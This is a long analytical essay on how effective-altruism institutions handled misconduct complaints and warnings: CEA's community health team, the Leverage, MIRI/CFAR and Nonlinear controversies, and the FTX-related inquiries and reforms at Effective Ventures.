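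The boards knew their decisions would bind projects only while those projects were part of EV. They published as much as they did partly because projects leaving EV would set their own policies without access to the full facts.

### The case for an outside ombudsperson

The team's independence remains the harder problem. CEA pays the caseworkers, and since taking over EA Funds it also makes grants to people the caseworkers may hear complaints about. Ross led the team while sitting on EV's American board, although she stepped aside from the boards' review. In February 2025, CEA still listed her as the contact for concerns about the team.

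CEA also runs the forum where people argued about the case. Shortly before the news broke, the forum's staff began testing a change that moved posts about the community off the main part of the front page. They said that nobody on their team had known about the Cotton-Barratt case, and no evidence contradicts them, but the timing made readers suspicious.

Confidentiality makes such suspicions hard to settle. The team cannot show that it was right to bar someone, or right not to, without exposing the people who confided in it. Several readers therefore wanted a contact outside CEA, such as an ombudsperson who receives complaints and does not answer to the managers concerned.

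Chana Messinger, the team's interim head in 2023, defended it in the comments on the announcement by Zabel and colleagues. She wanted more contact people, but thought that two separate teams might each see only part of a pattern. She added that CEA would be vouching for someone whose work it could not observe, and that if it found a person with the right skills and free time, it would want to hire them.

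Those objections to building a second general service are fair, but they apply less to another commenter's narrower proposal. He wanted an outsider for cases where the accused is a friend of the whole team or is above it in the chain of command, and some outside involvement whenever a very senior leader faces a serious allegation. Such cases should be rare, and the team's judgement is hardest to trust in them. CEA's interim director, Ben West, said at the time that an outside body had already offered to audit the team's general processes and that he thought CEA would probably accept. He added that earlier external reviews had produced mixed results.

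A later case showed a gap that the reforms had not closed. Complaints by CEA's own staff go to its HR department. According to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the community health team does not handle them, although it has given HR-style help to smaller organisations. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, the former CEA events organiser Fran (2026) wrote that in November 2024 a colleague she calls Riley produced a long document containing a sexualised account of Fran's rape, which had no connection with CEA. Riley sent it to HR, the chief executive and three others, and at least 11 people eventually had access to it.

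One recipient told Fran about it informally. Fran contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in until CEA told it not to get involved in an HR matter. CEA took no action for nine months, until she complained formally. Outside lawyers then found that Riley had harassed her, but CEA would not bar him from the events she organised, and she resigned. On appeal, a second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Riley had left by the end of the appeal. CEA paid Fran a settlement and did not ask for confidentiality.

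Robinson, who was chief executive when he received the document, apologised publicly. He said Riley had written it to complain about a colleague, and that staff had focused on handling that complaint confidentially and failed to act on the rest of the document. Fran replied that a document shared with 11 people was not a confidential complaint. She has also said the investigator found no sign that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. She suspects that her plan to write publicly changed the outcome, but accepts that she cannot know.

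The team had better rules after 2023 for the cases it took on, but in this instance CEA's managers decided that there was no case for it to handle. They could have made the same decision if the complaint had gone to an outside ombudsperson with no more authority than the team.

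## First-hand accounts and investigations by community members

CEA's complaints team can bar people from CEA conferences, but it has no authority over an independent organisation that treats its own staff badly. A former employee could sue, though this is hard if the work was informal and took place in several countries, and risky if their former boss is well connected where they hope to work next. Some people in this position have published their own accounts. In one case, a man with no official role spent about six months, on and off, collecting accounts from others.

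### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded the nonprofit Leverage Research in 2011. Its members at first lived and worked together in shared houses, in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. Much of their research was psychological, and they experimented on themselves to learn how people could become more capable. Leverage had early ties to effective altruism, but these had mostly soured by the time the original group broke up in 2019. Anders carried on with a smaller organisation of the same name.

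In autumn 2021, a writer using the name BayAreaHuman posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. The post listed facts that people close to the group had known for years but nobody had gathered publicly in one place. BayAreaHuman posted it then because Geoff Anders, Leverage's founder, was seeking money in a new field. The post mentioned former members who felt severely harmed but did not describe what had happened to them.

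Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, went much further in a personal essay published on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum. A commenter on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* highlighted her report that Anders had everyone who left sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage. The commenter wanted to see the wording, because an agreement that ruled out praise as well as criticism would distort the public picture less. The document's first commitment was that people would be generally positive about each other.

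Other people then said which parts of Zoe Curzi's account they could confirm. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 vouched for much of it. This visitor remembered people working about 80 hours a week and believing that a theory of Anders's had "solved psychology", but had not come across a non-disclosure agreement and had no firm view of the psychological effects. Testimony this specific is useful because readers can see which parts of the story now have two witnesses. The visitor had written about Leverage anonymously for years, and after one open comment received an email saying that Anders suspected them of writing an anonymous post from 2018.

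Anders called Curzi's essay "basically honest" and said he was deeply sorry. Leverage offered to pay for former staff's therapy and named four intermediaries for anyone who did not want to contact it directly. Its inquiry into its own past found that three to five of about 45 people had had extremely negative experiences. A commenter who had been checking claims about Leverage thought the inquiry's report explained the structural problems well but played down the fact that people with largely negative experiences had refused to talk to the investigators. The figure is better read as a minimum, because people who distrust an organisation are less likely to take part in its investigation of itself.

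Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, offered to pay for accounts of Leverage and would decide himself how much each one deserved. Anders objected in a set of notes, *Incentives and helping people to speak up*. He argued that people who thought Habryka wanted negative stories would exaggerate, perhaps without realising it, and that people who distrusted Habryka would not write at all. Anders suggested paying a flat $5,000 to each of the roughly 45 former members, whatever they had to say, and $1,000 to each of about 20 others, for a total of at most $245,000. A neutral judge could reject empty submissions. Anders had an obvious interest in the matter and admitted that he looked like someone who didn't want information to come out, but he was right about the incentive.

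According to LessWrong's *About Leverage Research*, most people agree that Leverage harmed some of its members, but some call it a cult and others a difficult experiment that adults were free to join. A long essay by Leverage's former head of operations, Cathleen, supports the second view. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, later investigated Leverage for an episode. In *I'm creating a deep dive podcast episode about (the original) Leverage Research*, he said he was holding many unrecorded interviews and agreeing with each person at the start how he could use what they told him.

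### MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She had been a researcher from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, and had attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning. She had said little in public before, largely out of fear, but the good reception of Curzi's essay made it easier to speak. She was also responding to a commentator who had praised established rationalist communities (the circles around LessWrong) for norms that prevent what happened at Leverage. Taylor thought these communities compared less favourably with Leverage than the commentator had suggested, and she connected her own mental health problems with the environment at and around MIRI and CFAR.

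MIRI had to decide whether to answer, and one of its leaders worried that if former employers joined in with criticism, people would conclude that they could not air complaints. The same leader said Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. A former CFAR worker said that one part of the picture matched "zero percent" of his experience. Another commenter guessed that an ordinary American who watched both groups would be at least ten times more horrified by Leverage's psychology team at its worst than by MIRI or CFAR. These replies can all be honest, since people in the same organisation may have different managers and friends.

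The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger. He wrote that Taylor had left out something important: she had belonged to a circle around a former head of MIRI who regarded MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. Alexander blamed this man's influence, rather than the two organisations, for her breakdown and for other people's.

Taylor responded that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), reporting that her first post had fallen from above 200 points before Alexander's comment to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Many readers evidently thought he had discredited her. Yet a stressful workplace and a harmful group of friends can both contribute to an illness, and commenters had no way to measure either. Alexander's comment also made claims about third parties, one of whom later corrected a personal detail. After interviewing several of the people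 involved, Alexander withdrew his claim that the former head of MIRI had been a major cause, but most readers had already voted and left the discussion.

Commenters also argued about how to report allegations. Under the post about Curzi's essay, one person wrote that "it has been alleged" that CFAR's leaders had tolerated serious harm by people around them. Another objected that a writer should either link to whoever made the allegation or take responsibility for it, because otherwise the accused can never settle it. He pointed out that CFAR had already publicly responded to one such allegation, denying that it had known of the abuse but admitting serious failures in noticing it.

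### How the Nonlinear investigation began

An investigator examined the third case, which concerned Nonlinear. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded the organisation in 2021 to run small projects in effective altruism and AI safety, such as prizes, a podcast and a charity incubator. Spartz funded most of it with money from selling earlier businesses. The founders travelled between rented houses with Emerson's brother Drew, and two employees lived with them for part of 2022.

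Ben Pace used to decide who could work from a shared office run by Lightcone. When Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit in early 2023, Pace checked their references. Most were good, but one person passed on complaints from former employees who were afraid to come forward. Pace let the visit go ahead, because anyone could abuse a system that excluded people on vague anonymous reports. On the first day, someone else in the office told him they were extremely worried about having the visitors there and knew two employees who had had terrible experiences working with Woods and Spartz. Over lunch, Woods told Pace not to trust one of her former employees and described a policy under which she and her staff would not say bad things about each other.

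In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Pace estimated that his investigation took 100 to 200 hours. He spent more than 30 of those on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, and promised most of them strict confidentiality. He also read messages and bank records. He gave the two employees the pseudonyms "Alice" and "Chloe", and paid each of them $5,000 of his own money after publication.

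Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information and not tried to give a balanced picture. He advised them to ask how bad the worst credible material about any organisation would look, and to adjust their opinion only by the difference. He attached probabilities to his conclusions. For example, he was 85% sure that both women had credible reasons to fear retaliation far beyond anything at comparable organisations, and 90% sure that they had left hurt, poorer and no further along in their careers.

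The founders spoke to Pace for three hours before publication, and Spartz approved a written paraphrase of their side. Much of the dispute was about what the events meant:

| Subject | The employees' account | Nonlinear's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1,000 a month plus living costs, with no clear rule on what Nonlinear would cover | The same sums, which together made a fairly standard package |
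| Driving | Chloe drove without a licence for one to two months, with strong encouragement | True, but she was keen to learn and the likely fine was small |
| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border and called it safe | They asked but did not push hard, and dropped it on learning that a prescription was needed |
| Food | When Alice was ill with covid, nobody would go out for vegan food and she barely ate for two days | They had vegan food in the house and bought and cooked more |
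| Speaking out | The founders threatened Alice's career after she left | Alice was spreading falsehoods, and the messages look different in full |

Pace gave most weight to the last row. He thought adults may agree to bad jobs, but he would not work with people who frightened former staff into silence. A commenter quoted a message in which Woods told Alice that her career in EA "would be over with a few DMs". Several readers thought no context could excuse that. Habryka could imagine context that might, but he doubted that any applied here.

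### The request for more time

Pace told Nonlinear about the planned article on a Friday and published it the following week. Nonlinear asked him to wait another week while it gathered evidence. When he refused, Spartz emailed Lightcone, threatening to sue it and Pace for libel and seek the maximum damages.

Habryka defended the refusal, arguing that if the accused have a draft and the public does not, they can put pressure on the sources. At that stage, the sources cannot point friends or employers to a public article that explains what is happening. He thought the threat to sue confirmed this danger. Pace had also promised his sources not to alert Nonlinear until late in the process, and believed he would not have got the evidence otherwise.

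Greenberg, who was friendly with people on both sides, saw a nearly final draft the day before publication and found errors he considered serious. Pace had quoted harsh staff reviews of Spartz's old company as if they were about Spartz, although they dated from after he left. Greenberg also had text messages that strongly contradicted another damaging claim. Pace changed both passages within hours. He said that Greenberg's comments had improved the article, though some of Greenberg's own information was wrong.

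These corrections are a good argument for a short delay. If one reader could find two errors in an evening, the people with the contracts and messages would probably have found more. One commenter suggested a compromise in which Pace would set a date, stop answering Nonlinear's messages and let it publish its reply at the same time. That would have taken up none of Pace's time and given the founders little chance to change his mind. The sources would still have risked retaliation during the extra days, but the founders already knew the complaints and had evidently guessed who was making them, so keeping the draft from them protected the sources less than it would have a week earlier.

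Other readers urged Nonlinear to post a plain list of the claims it considered false, which would have taken an hour or two, and to add the proof later. Woods replied that rebutting a single claim had taken hours. She chose to rebut the claim about vegan food, and posted screenshots showing that the founders had offered Alice food and that Woods had gone out for more while ill herself. Some readers thought this proved Pace had published a falsehood, but one thought the screenshots made Alice's story more believable.

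### The rebuttal and the critique

Woods published the full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), three months later, with contracts, recordings, screenshots and an appendix of about 200 pages. The founders had earlier counted 85 claims they disputed. A week's delay would therefore have been enough to fix some factual errors but not to produce this document.

Woods's rebuttal, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, called Pace well-intentioned but said he had relied on the word of two unhappy people and on cropped screenshots. Woods pointed out that the complaints came from only 2 of 21 employees. Most of the others had worked remotely, though, and Alice and Chloe were the two who had lived with their employers. Woods also attacked Alice's credibility at length, alleging that she had accused most of her previous employers of abuse. Pace had already heard that Alice was untrustworthy, but he had found her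 willing to show him documents, and he noted that Chloe, whose honesty nobody seemed to question, described much the same treatment.

Days later TracingWoodgrains, a writer outside effective altruism, criticised the investigation in *Effective Aspersions* (2023). He asked effective altruists to imagine a newspaper spending six months collecting only bad stories about them, paying their fiercest critics for help, and refusing to look at contrary evidence before publishing. He argued that they would be outraged, and should hold their own investigators to the same standard. He said that Pace had published clear falsehoods that ordinary fact-checking would have caught, and that readers had been too willing to excuse this.

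The comparison is fair on fact-checking, which a newspaper would have done better. It works less well for the sources, because a large movement can defend itself against a newspaper far more easily than two former assistants can defend themselves against their old boss. One of Pace's colleagues answered that there had been strong reasons to depart from normal practice, but was not confident that the decision had been right. Habryka complained that nobody had shown the critique to him or Pace in advance, saying he could have disproved one or two of its claims. A reader asked whether he had noticed that his complaint resembled the one made about Pace's investigation.

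They also disagreed about libel. TracingWoodgrains saw the threat of a lawsuit as a last resort for people facing ruin, and as an expensive bet that the other side is wrong. A commenter replied furiously that rich people use such threats to silence critics whether or not they have a case. Both happen, and which one usually depends on money. American law allows claims over false statements of fact but not over pure opinion, and a private individual can win more easily than a public figure. One commenter thought Spartz would count as private and might win if the key statements were false. Habryka believed that Lightcone, with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, could afford to defend itself. Alice, who had about €700 in the bank when she quit, could not have.

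### Who judges the investigator?

Pace gathered the evidence, decided whom to believe and recommended that professional communities exclude Nonlinear. A court or a properly commissioned inquiry would divide at least some of these jobs among different people. He also had ties to the case. He first heard a bad report of Nonlinear from a friend he knew fairly well, who was also a friend of Chloe's. His employer runs the site where he published, and his boss, Habryka, had a say in how much time the investigation got. Pace disclosed most of this, and no one has shown that it changed his findings, but Nonlinear's friends would have found an outsider easier to trust.

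Pace's choice of witnesses also mattered. Minh, a former remote intern, said that he had enjoyed working at Nonlinear until April 2023, that he was easy to find and that Pace had never contacted him. He acknowledged that his experience was little evidence about life in the shared house, but it is relevant to the broader claims about the founders' character. Some people who praised Nonlinear in the comments did so after Woods or others had asked them to, though one said Woods had made it clear there was no pressure. Such requests are reasonable, but it is also fair to expect commenters to disclose them. Forum moderators looked into whether this amounted to an organised campaign.

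The $5,000 payments raised the same question Anders had asked about Habryka's bounty. Pace described them as compensation for courage and for dozens of hours of work. Money that sources learn about only after telling their stories cannot have shaped those stories, but it can influence the next person deciding whether to talk, and it gives the accused an easy criticism to make. Reimbursing time at a rate announced in advance to all witnesses, including friendly ones, would have addressed both concerns.

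Nobody had a duty to correct the record. Pace linked to the replies and logged his edits, but he made only a few. One removed Drew Spartz from the list of people he said had intimidated the employees. Just over a week after publishing, in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), he announced that he was finished with the subject, so when the 200-page appendix appeared there was no investigator to go through it. Readers voted on the posts instead, and LessWrong's *Nonlinear (org)* (2023) lists the accusation at 323 points, the rebuttal at 104 and the critique at 188. The same people could reasonably approve of both the accusation and the critique, but a prospective employee can't tell from the scores which of the 85 disputed claims are true.

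### What changed

Nonlinear's founders told Pace that having employees live with them had gone badly and that they would not do it again. According to the two women, the founders had already stopped using unpaid interns after complaints. CEA's community health team then revealed that it had known about many of the concerns. It had kept Nonlinear from giving talks about its work at that year's conferences and had been considering a ban since May. One reader commented that anyone treated this way would have done better to go public if a private complaint achieved only that.

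Leverage made its biggest reforms before Curzi published her essay. After 2019 it narrowed its work, separated staff's jobs from their private lives and published more. The essay led to the apology, the therapy money and the inquiry. In the 2021 discussions, Anna Salamon of CFAR said that CFAR's staff were taking more care not to speak for one another or keep up a shared story that people had to pretend to believe.

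Later investigators had some useful examples to follow, such as Greenberg's agreed terms for interviews and TracingWoodgrains's case for checking facts with the accused, but no institution to carry out the work. In 2021 a commenter on the Leverage case had proposed regular public evaluations of small organisations, including investigations where there were warning signs. But the Nonlinear inquiry two years later began because the founders had asked to use an office and the man screening visitors checked their references.

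## Warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried and the investigations after FTX

The people who looked into Leverage and Nonlinear had small budgets and no legal powers. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, EV faced a regulator that could demand its documents. EV also hired a law firm to investigate, at a cost of more than $750,000 including related work. Neither inquiry found that anyone at EV knew FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was stealing from his customers. But neither published anything about what the movement's leaders had been hearing about him since 2018. The only accounts of that are press reports and the leaders' own recollections, which often disagree with each other.

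### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement before he was rich. William MacAskill met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. Bankman-Fried supplied at least a tenth of what 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years, according to calculations in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), an anonymous Forum post that collects the public evidence. He also worked at CEA for about two months.

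In autumn 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. Two donors from the movement provided the initial funding. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Many of the first employees were effective altruists who planned to give most of their pay away.

Within months the other managers wanted Bankman-Fried to leave. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, reports that four executives called him to a meeting in April 2018, offered to buy him out and said they would quit if he refused. He left without a word and refused the next day, so they resigned, along with about half of the 30 staff. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, of "misreporting numbers" and of failing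 to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that he would lie for his own gain.

People who were at Alameda remember Bankman-Fried differently. One told TIME that he had threatened to destroy them and had said that MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky would believe him over them. A former employee who quit in the same split replied in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, agreeing that Alameda's accounts were a mess and describing Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. But the former employee also said that Bankman-Fried had not minded them warning job applicants to stay away, and that Alameda had paid them in cash for shares it had not promised in any signed contract.

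### What the leaders say they heard

TIME reported that three leaders, MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, received warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Beckstead later ran the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for giving to the movement. According to four people who knew about the conversations, Mac Aulay and others told the three leaders that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that he had made himself sole owner of Alameda after promising to share it, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Karnofsky did not answer TIME's questions, and MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer them because EV's law firm was still investigating.

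MacAskill gave his version 13 months later, in podcasts and in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). He recalled former Alameda staff describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and always inclined to double down. His account differs from TIME's in three ways:

- TIME's sources say the warnings began in the weeks before the April confrontation, while MacAskill says he heard about the dispute only afterwards.
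- The complaints he lists are about competence and appetite for risk, and none is about honesty.
- He told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that he had heard of only one relationship with a colleague, in 2022, and nothing bad about it.

They also disagree about a phone call in late 2018. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who was with Mac Aulay at the time, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill said he did not remember threatening anyone. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

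As the anonymous post pointed out, MacAskill had not said that nobody raised Bankman-Fried's ethics with him. He may honestly remember only the complaints that struck him as important at the time, but a clear denial or admission would have been more useful to readers than a list of other complaints.

MacAskill gave better evidence on why the warnings faded. The investor most involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda. Those who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it made a fortune. By 2022, people with old grievances were trading on FTX, advising the Future Fund or taking its grants. One of them wrote that events seemed to have proved their gloomy predictions wrong. MacAskill showed his summary to several people who had left or reduced their investment, and they said it was accurate.

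A commenter answered that people who stayed on good terms with FTX also kept their access to its money, so their behaviour was weak evidence of what they thought of Bankman-Fried. Alameda's success disproved the prediction that it would fail, but was not evidence of whether he had misled his investors.

### His seat on CEA's board

Throughout the split, Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's (later EV's) American charity. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. TIME reported that MacAskill helped conduct an internal investigation concerning CEA and Alameda in 2019. Each report relies on one unnamed person. The two reports may describe the same event, in which case one has the wrong date. CEA declined to comment to Semafor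 and did not answer TIME's questions about why Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019.

MacAskill does not mention an inquiry. He says he asked the investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried step down, because he brought no special skills and CEA now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him. Bankman-Fried was also becoming busier. CEA began to reform the board in mid-2019, and he agreed to leave.

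These accounts are compatible if the inquiry was informal and reached no conclusion. But someone who still had money in Alameda was a poor choice to advise on whether its owner should govern a charity. If trustees discussed the allegations, they probably left minutes or emails, so this dispute should be the easiest to settle.

### The message of July 2022

The last known warning came four months before the collapse. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in the anonymous post, someone told a private Slack group of leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The sender added that some circles already thought very badly of him, that people associated him closely with effective altruism, and that his reputation might get much worse. A member of the group told the magazine that hardly anyone responded except to thank the sender, and that the member could not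 imagine the leaders had missed the warning.

MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message. According to the anonymous post, by July 2024 no leader had publicly acknowledged it except to deny having seen it. The sender admitted having no data on how likely the worst outcome was, so the message proved nothing, but it gave readers a reason to make enquiries. Enquiries might have made a difference at EV, where some projects were spending money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid.

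### Bad conduct and fraud

Nobody has shown that these leaders knew about the fraud. Those who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had not warned of specific crimes or foreseen anything on this scale. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so the people who left Alameda in 2018 could not have seen it.

One commenter on MacAskill's post had worried about a different kind of failure at FTX. In November 2021 they estimated a 10% chance each year that customers would lose money, thinking of hackers and bad investments, and they halved the figure the following March. They had also told someone that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens, and later found that this person had forgotten most of it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate in March 2022 was a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year.

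Missing the fraud is therefore forgivable, but recommending Bankman-Fried is harder to defend, because vouching for someone implies more than not knowing of any crime. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since said he hates that he helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

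Some effective altruists think the warnings get too much attention. One argued that rumours are a bad way to detect fraud, and that nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was executives hearing gossip. Another replied that "rumour" is a misleading word for former colleagues reporting serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Both are right. Such reports can't show what happens to customers' deposits, but they are very relevant to whether a charity should promote someone.

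The former employee who answered TIME wanted routine checks, even when no one had noticed a warning sign. MacAskill thought pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped a little, but knowing how badly he ran FTX would have helped much more. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and a charity can ask about all three before taking millions of dollars from a company.

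### The regulator's inquiry

EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after the filing. The commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and used its powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and others. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had governed the charity, including how they handled funders and conflicts of interest. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is the only full report an official investigator has published on EV and FTX.

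The commission praised the trustees' handling of the money. Those without links to FTX had quickly set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity held from FTX, and had asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before dealing with it.

The commission's governance findings were more mixed. Two trustees also had roles at FTX's charities. Beckstead was chief executive of its foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and people could not always tell whom they were acting for. EV UK gave trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require them to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. It also had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew. But the commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX grants or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

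Effective Ventures (2024) said that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing" and quoted the Charity Commission's remark that it had sought to "put these things right". The first half of the commission's sentence identifies "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance. Amy Spiller, the commission's head of investigations, was satisfied that the charity was on a surer footing.

The commission's report does not mention the Alameda split or the Slack message, a large gap in its coverage of the warnings. The inquiry examined whether British trustees had met their legal duties. Bankman-Fried had sat on the board of the American charity, which the commission does not regulate.

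Most of the FTX money had gone to the American charity too. In December 2023 Zachary Robinson, who ran it, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that the two charities had paid $26,786,503 to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for FTX's creditors. This equalled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid about $4.2 million, so the American charity paid roughly $22.5 million, or 84%. The Charity Commission had no part in the negotiations. EV used only money that had come from FTX or whose original donor supported using it this way, so projects could promise new donors that their gifts would not go towards the settlement.

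### The law firm's inquiry

EV's own investigation was best placed to cover the warnings. Soon after the collapse, EV hired the law firm Mintz to look into its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the team, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people, went through tens of thousands of documents, and finished in September 2023.

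Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud, and evidence from the trial supported this. Halperin (2023) told the Forum that three FTX executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. The three were cooperating with prosecutors and had good reason to name anyone else who knew. Halperin also praised the dedication of the people he had met at EV's projects, which is odd for an independent investigator to say about a client.

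EV published that finding and almost nothing else. It said that a fuller account could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court. It did not publish the terms of the investigation, so people have argued about what Mintz was looking for. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), Rob Bensinger first described the purpose as measuring EV's legal risk, then decided that it had probably been slightly broader. Robinson later said that the aims included finding out whether anyone's conduct should affect their holding an influential position. If Mintz pursued this, it may have collected much of the evidence on the warnings, but only the people who received its findings know whether it did.

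### Why leaders said so little

Effective altruists are used to leaders who explain themselves at length, and many were dismayed when the people closest to FTX went quiet. Legal advice was a major reason. In late 2022, Effective Ventures (EV) required its staff and directors to get central approval for any public comment on FTX. Its lawyers had warned repeatedly that public statements were risky, and one person's blog post could have drawn every EV project into a lawsuit. EV relaxed the rule considerably in February 2023.

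MacAskill drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his personal lawyers strongly opposed publishing it. By March 2023 he felt ready to speak. He recalls Mintz then telling him that his draft came close to making the firm consider resigning from the investigation, because his words might influence other witnesses. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him. He finally recorded podcasts in March 2024.

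This is a reasonable excuse for part of the delay. Investigators have to protect testimony, and MacAskill's links to FTX gave him good reason to listen to his lawyers. A commenter pointed out that a charity also has to weigh the public interest against its own legal safety, and that lawyers are poor judges of how silence affects a community. Robinson eventually reached a similar view, saying that the policy had seriously damaged trust, though he was unsure whether it had been a mistake overall. When EV pressed its lawyers for their reasons, it often found that their advice had been too broad.

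In March 2023 MacAskill, Beckstead and EV all told TIME that they could not comment while the investigation was under way. EV did not publish the details after the investigation ended, so readers had to rely on MacAskill's memory of conversations from six years earlier.

### EV's reforms

Before FTX collapsed, neither of EV's charities had a chief executive, so part-time volunteer boards made the executive decisions. EV had no in-house lawyer until July 2022. It appointed an interim chief executive in Britain in November 2022 and another, Robinson, in America in January 2023. It then hired a full-time legal team, put more experienced people in charge of finance and stopped projects from spending money that donors had promised but not yet given. Directors now declare their investments, gifts and close relationships when they join, and say before each vote whether they have a conflict of interest.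 Robinson said EV made all these changes without waiting for the Charity Commission to recommend them.

Every director on both of EV's boards left. Few of the departures resembled a penalty for mistakes over FTX, although EV has presented them as reform. Beckstead and MacAskill had to stay out of all FTX business and could no longer contribute much. Others were exhausted, and one resigned over misconduct. Rebecca Kagan quit because she disagreed with the rest of the leadership. Oliver Habryka had asked repeatedly whether any staff member lost a job over FTX, and knew of none who had.

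In February 2021, after American prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, CEA promised a policy for checking all its donors. It had already hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. The FTX money still arrived the following year. The new policy covers people who give, or seem likely to give, more than $50,000. EV's screening tool mostly searches for existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour, so it would probably clear a fraudster who hasn't been caught. Robinson doubted that the new checks would have exposed FTX.

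Another change to EV's donor policy may matter more. EV now gives greater weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and keeps a list of people whose money it will refuse. Complaints like those from Alameda in 2018 would now count, if someone passed them on.

The revised whistleblowing policy would not have ensured that. It is easier to find than the old one and gives staff several contacts, some more involved in effective altruism than others. Staff can also write anonymously to the boards, and those in Britain can get independent advice. These are sensible improvements for employees, but the people who complained about Bankman-Fried worked at Alameda and took their concerns to leaders they knew.

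Effective Ventures' most drastic reform was its decision to close. Most of its projects wanted to leave, and the boards accepted that a bad donor to one project should not be able to endanger all the others. Smaller organisations with their own boards should get closer supervision, but each will have to do its own checks on donors, and no single body will see every complaint about a donor who gives to several of them.

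### Kagan's resignation and the missing inquiry

Kagan left EV's American board in 2023 and at first kept her reasons private. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she explained that her disagreement was mainly about what the board and the movement's leaders had done before and after FTX collapsed. She said that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, and that they were "uninterested in reforms or investigations" once the fraud came out. She supported returning the money and breaking up EV, but also wanted an outside investigation with public results and clarity about who, if anyone, leads the movement.

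Her account matters because she saw the boards' response from the inside, but it is very short. She named nobody and described no particular decision, so readers cannot check her claims against other evidence.

Others also wanted a wider inquiry. Bensinger asked for one that same month, and the anonymous post followed in July 2024 with pages of unanswered questions. In November 2023, Julia Wise and her two colleagues on the organisational reform project had listed a comprehensive investigation among four promising ideas that they lacked the capacity to carry out. A community member posted a personal attempt at a review, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* (2024), but as a volunteer could not make CEA hand over its emails.

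Bensinger asked someone involved in the movement's response why no inquiry had happened, and was given mostly practical reasons. The person said that everyone was overworked, that law firms were not well suited to this sort of question, and that lawyers were telling people to keep quiet. Some meetings had taken place under confidentiality rules, and a court might order an investigator to hand over notes. The person also thought that many leaders found the subject dull because they believed they already knew what had happened, though even if they were right, this did not inform people who had not been involved.

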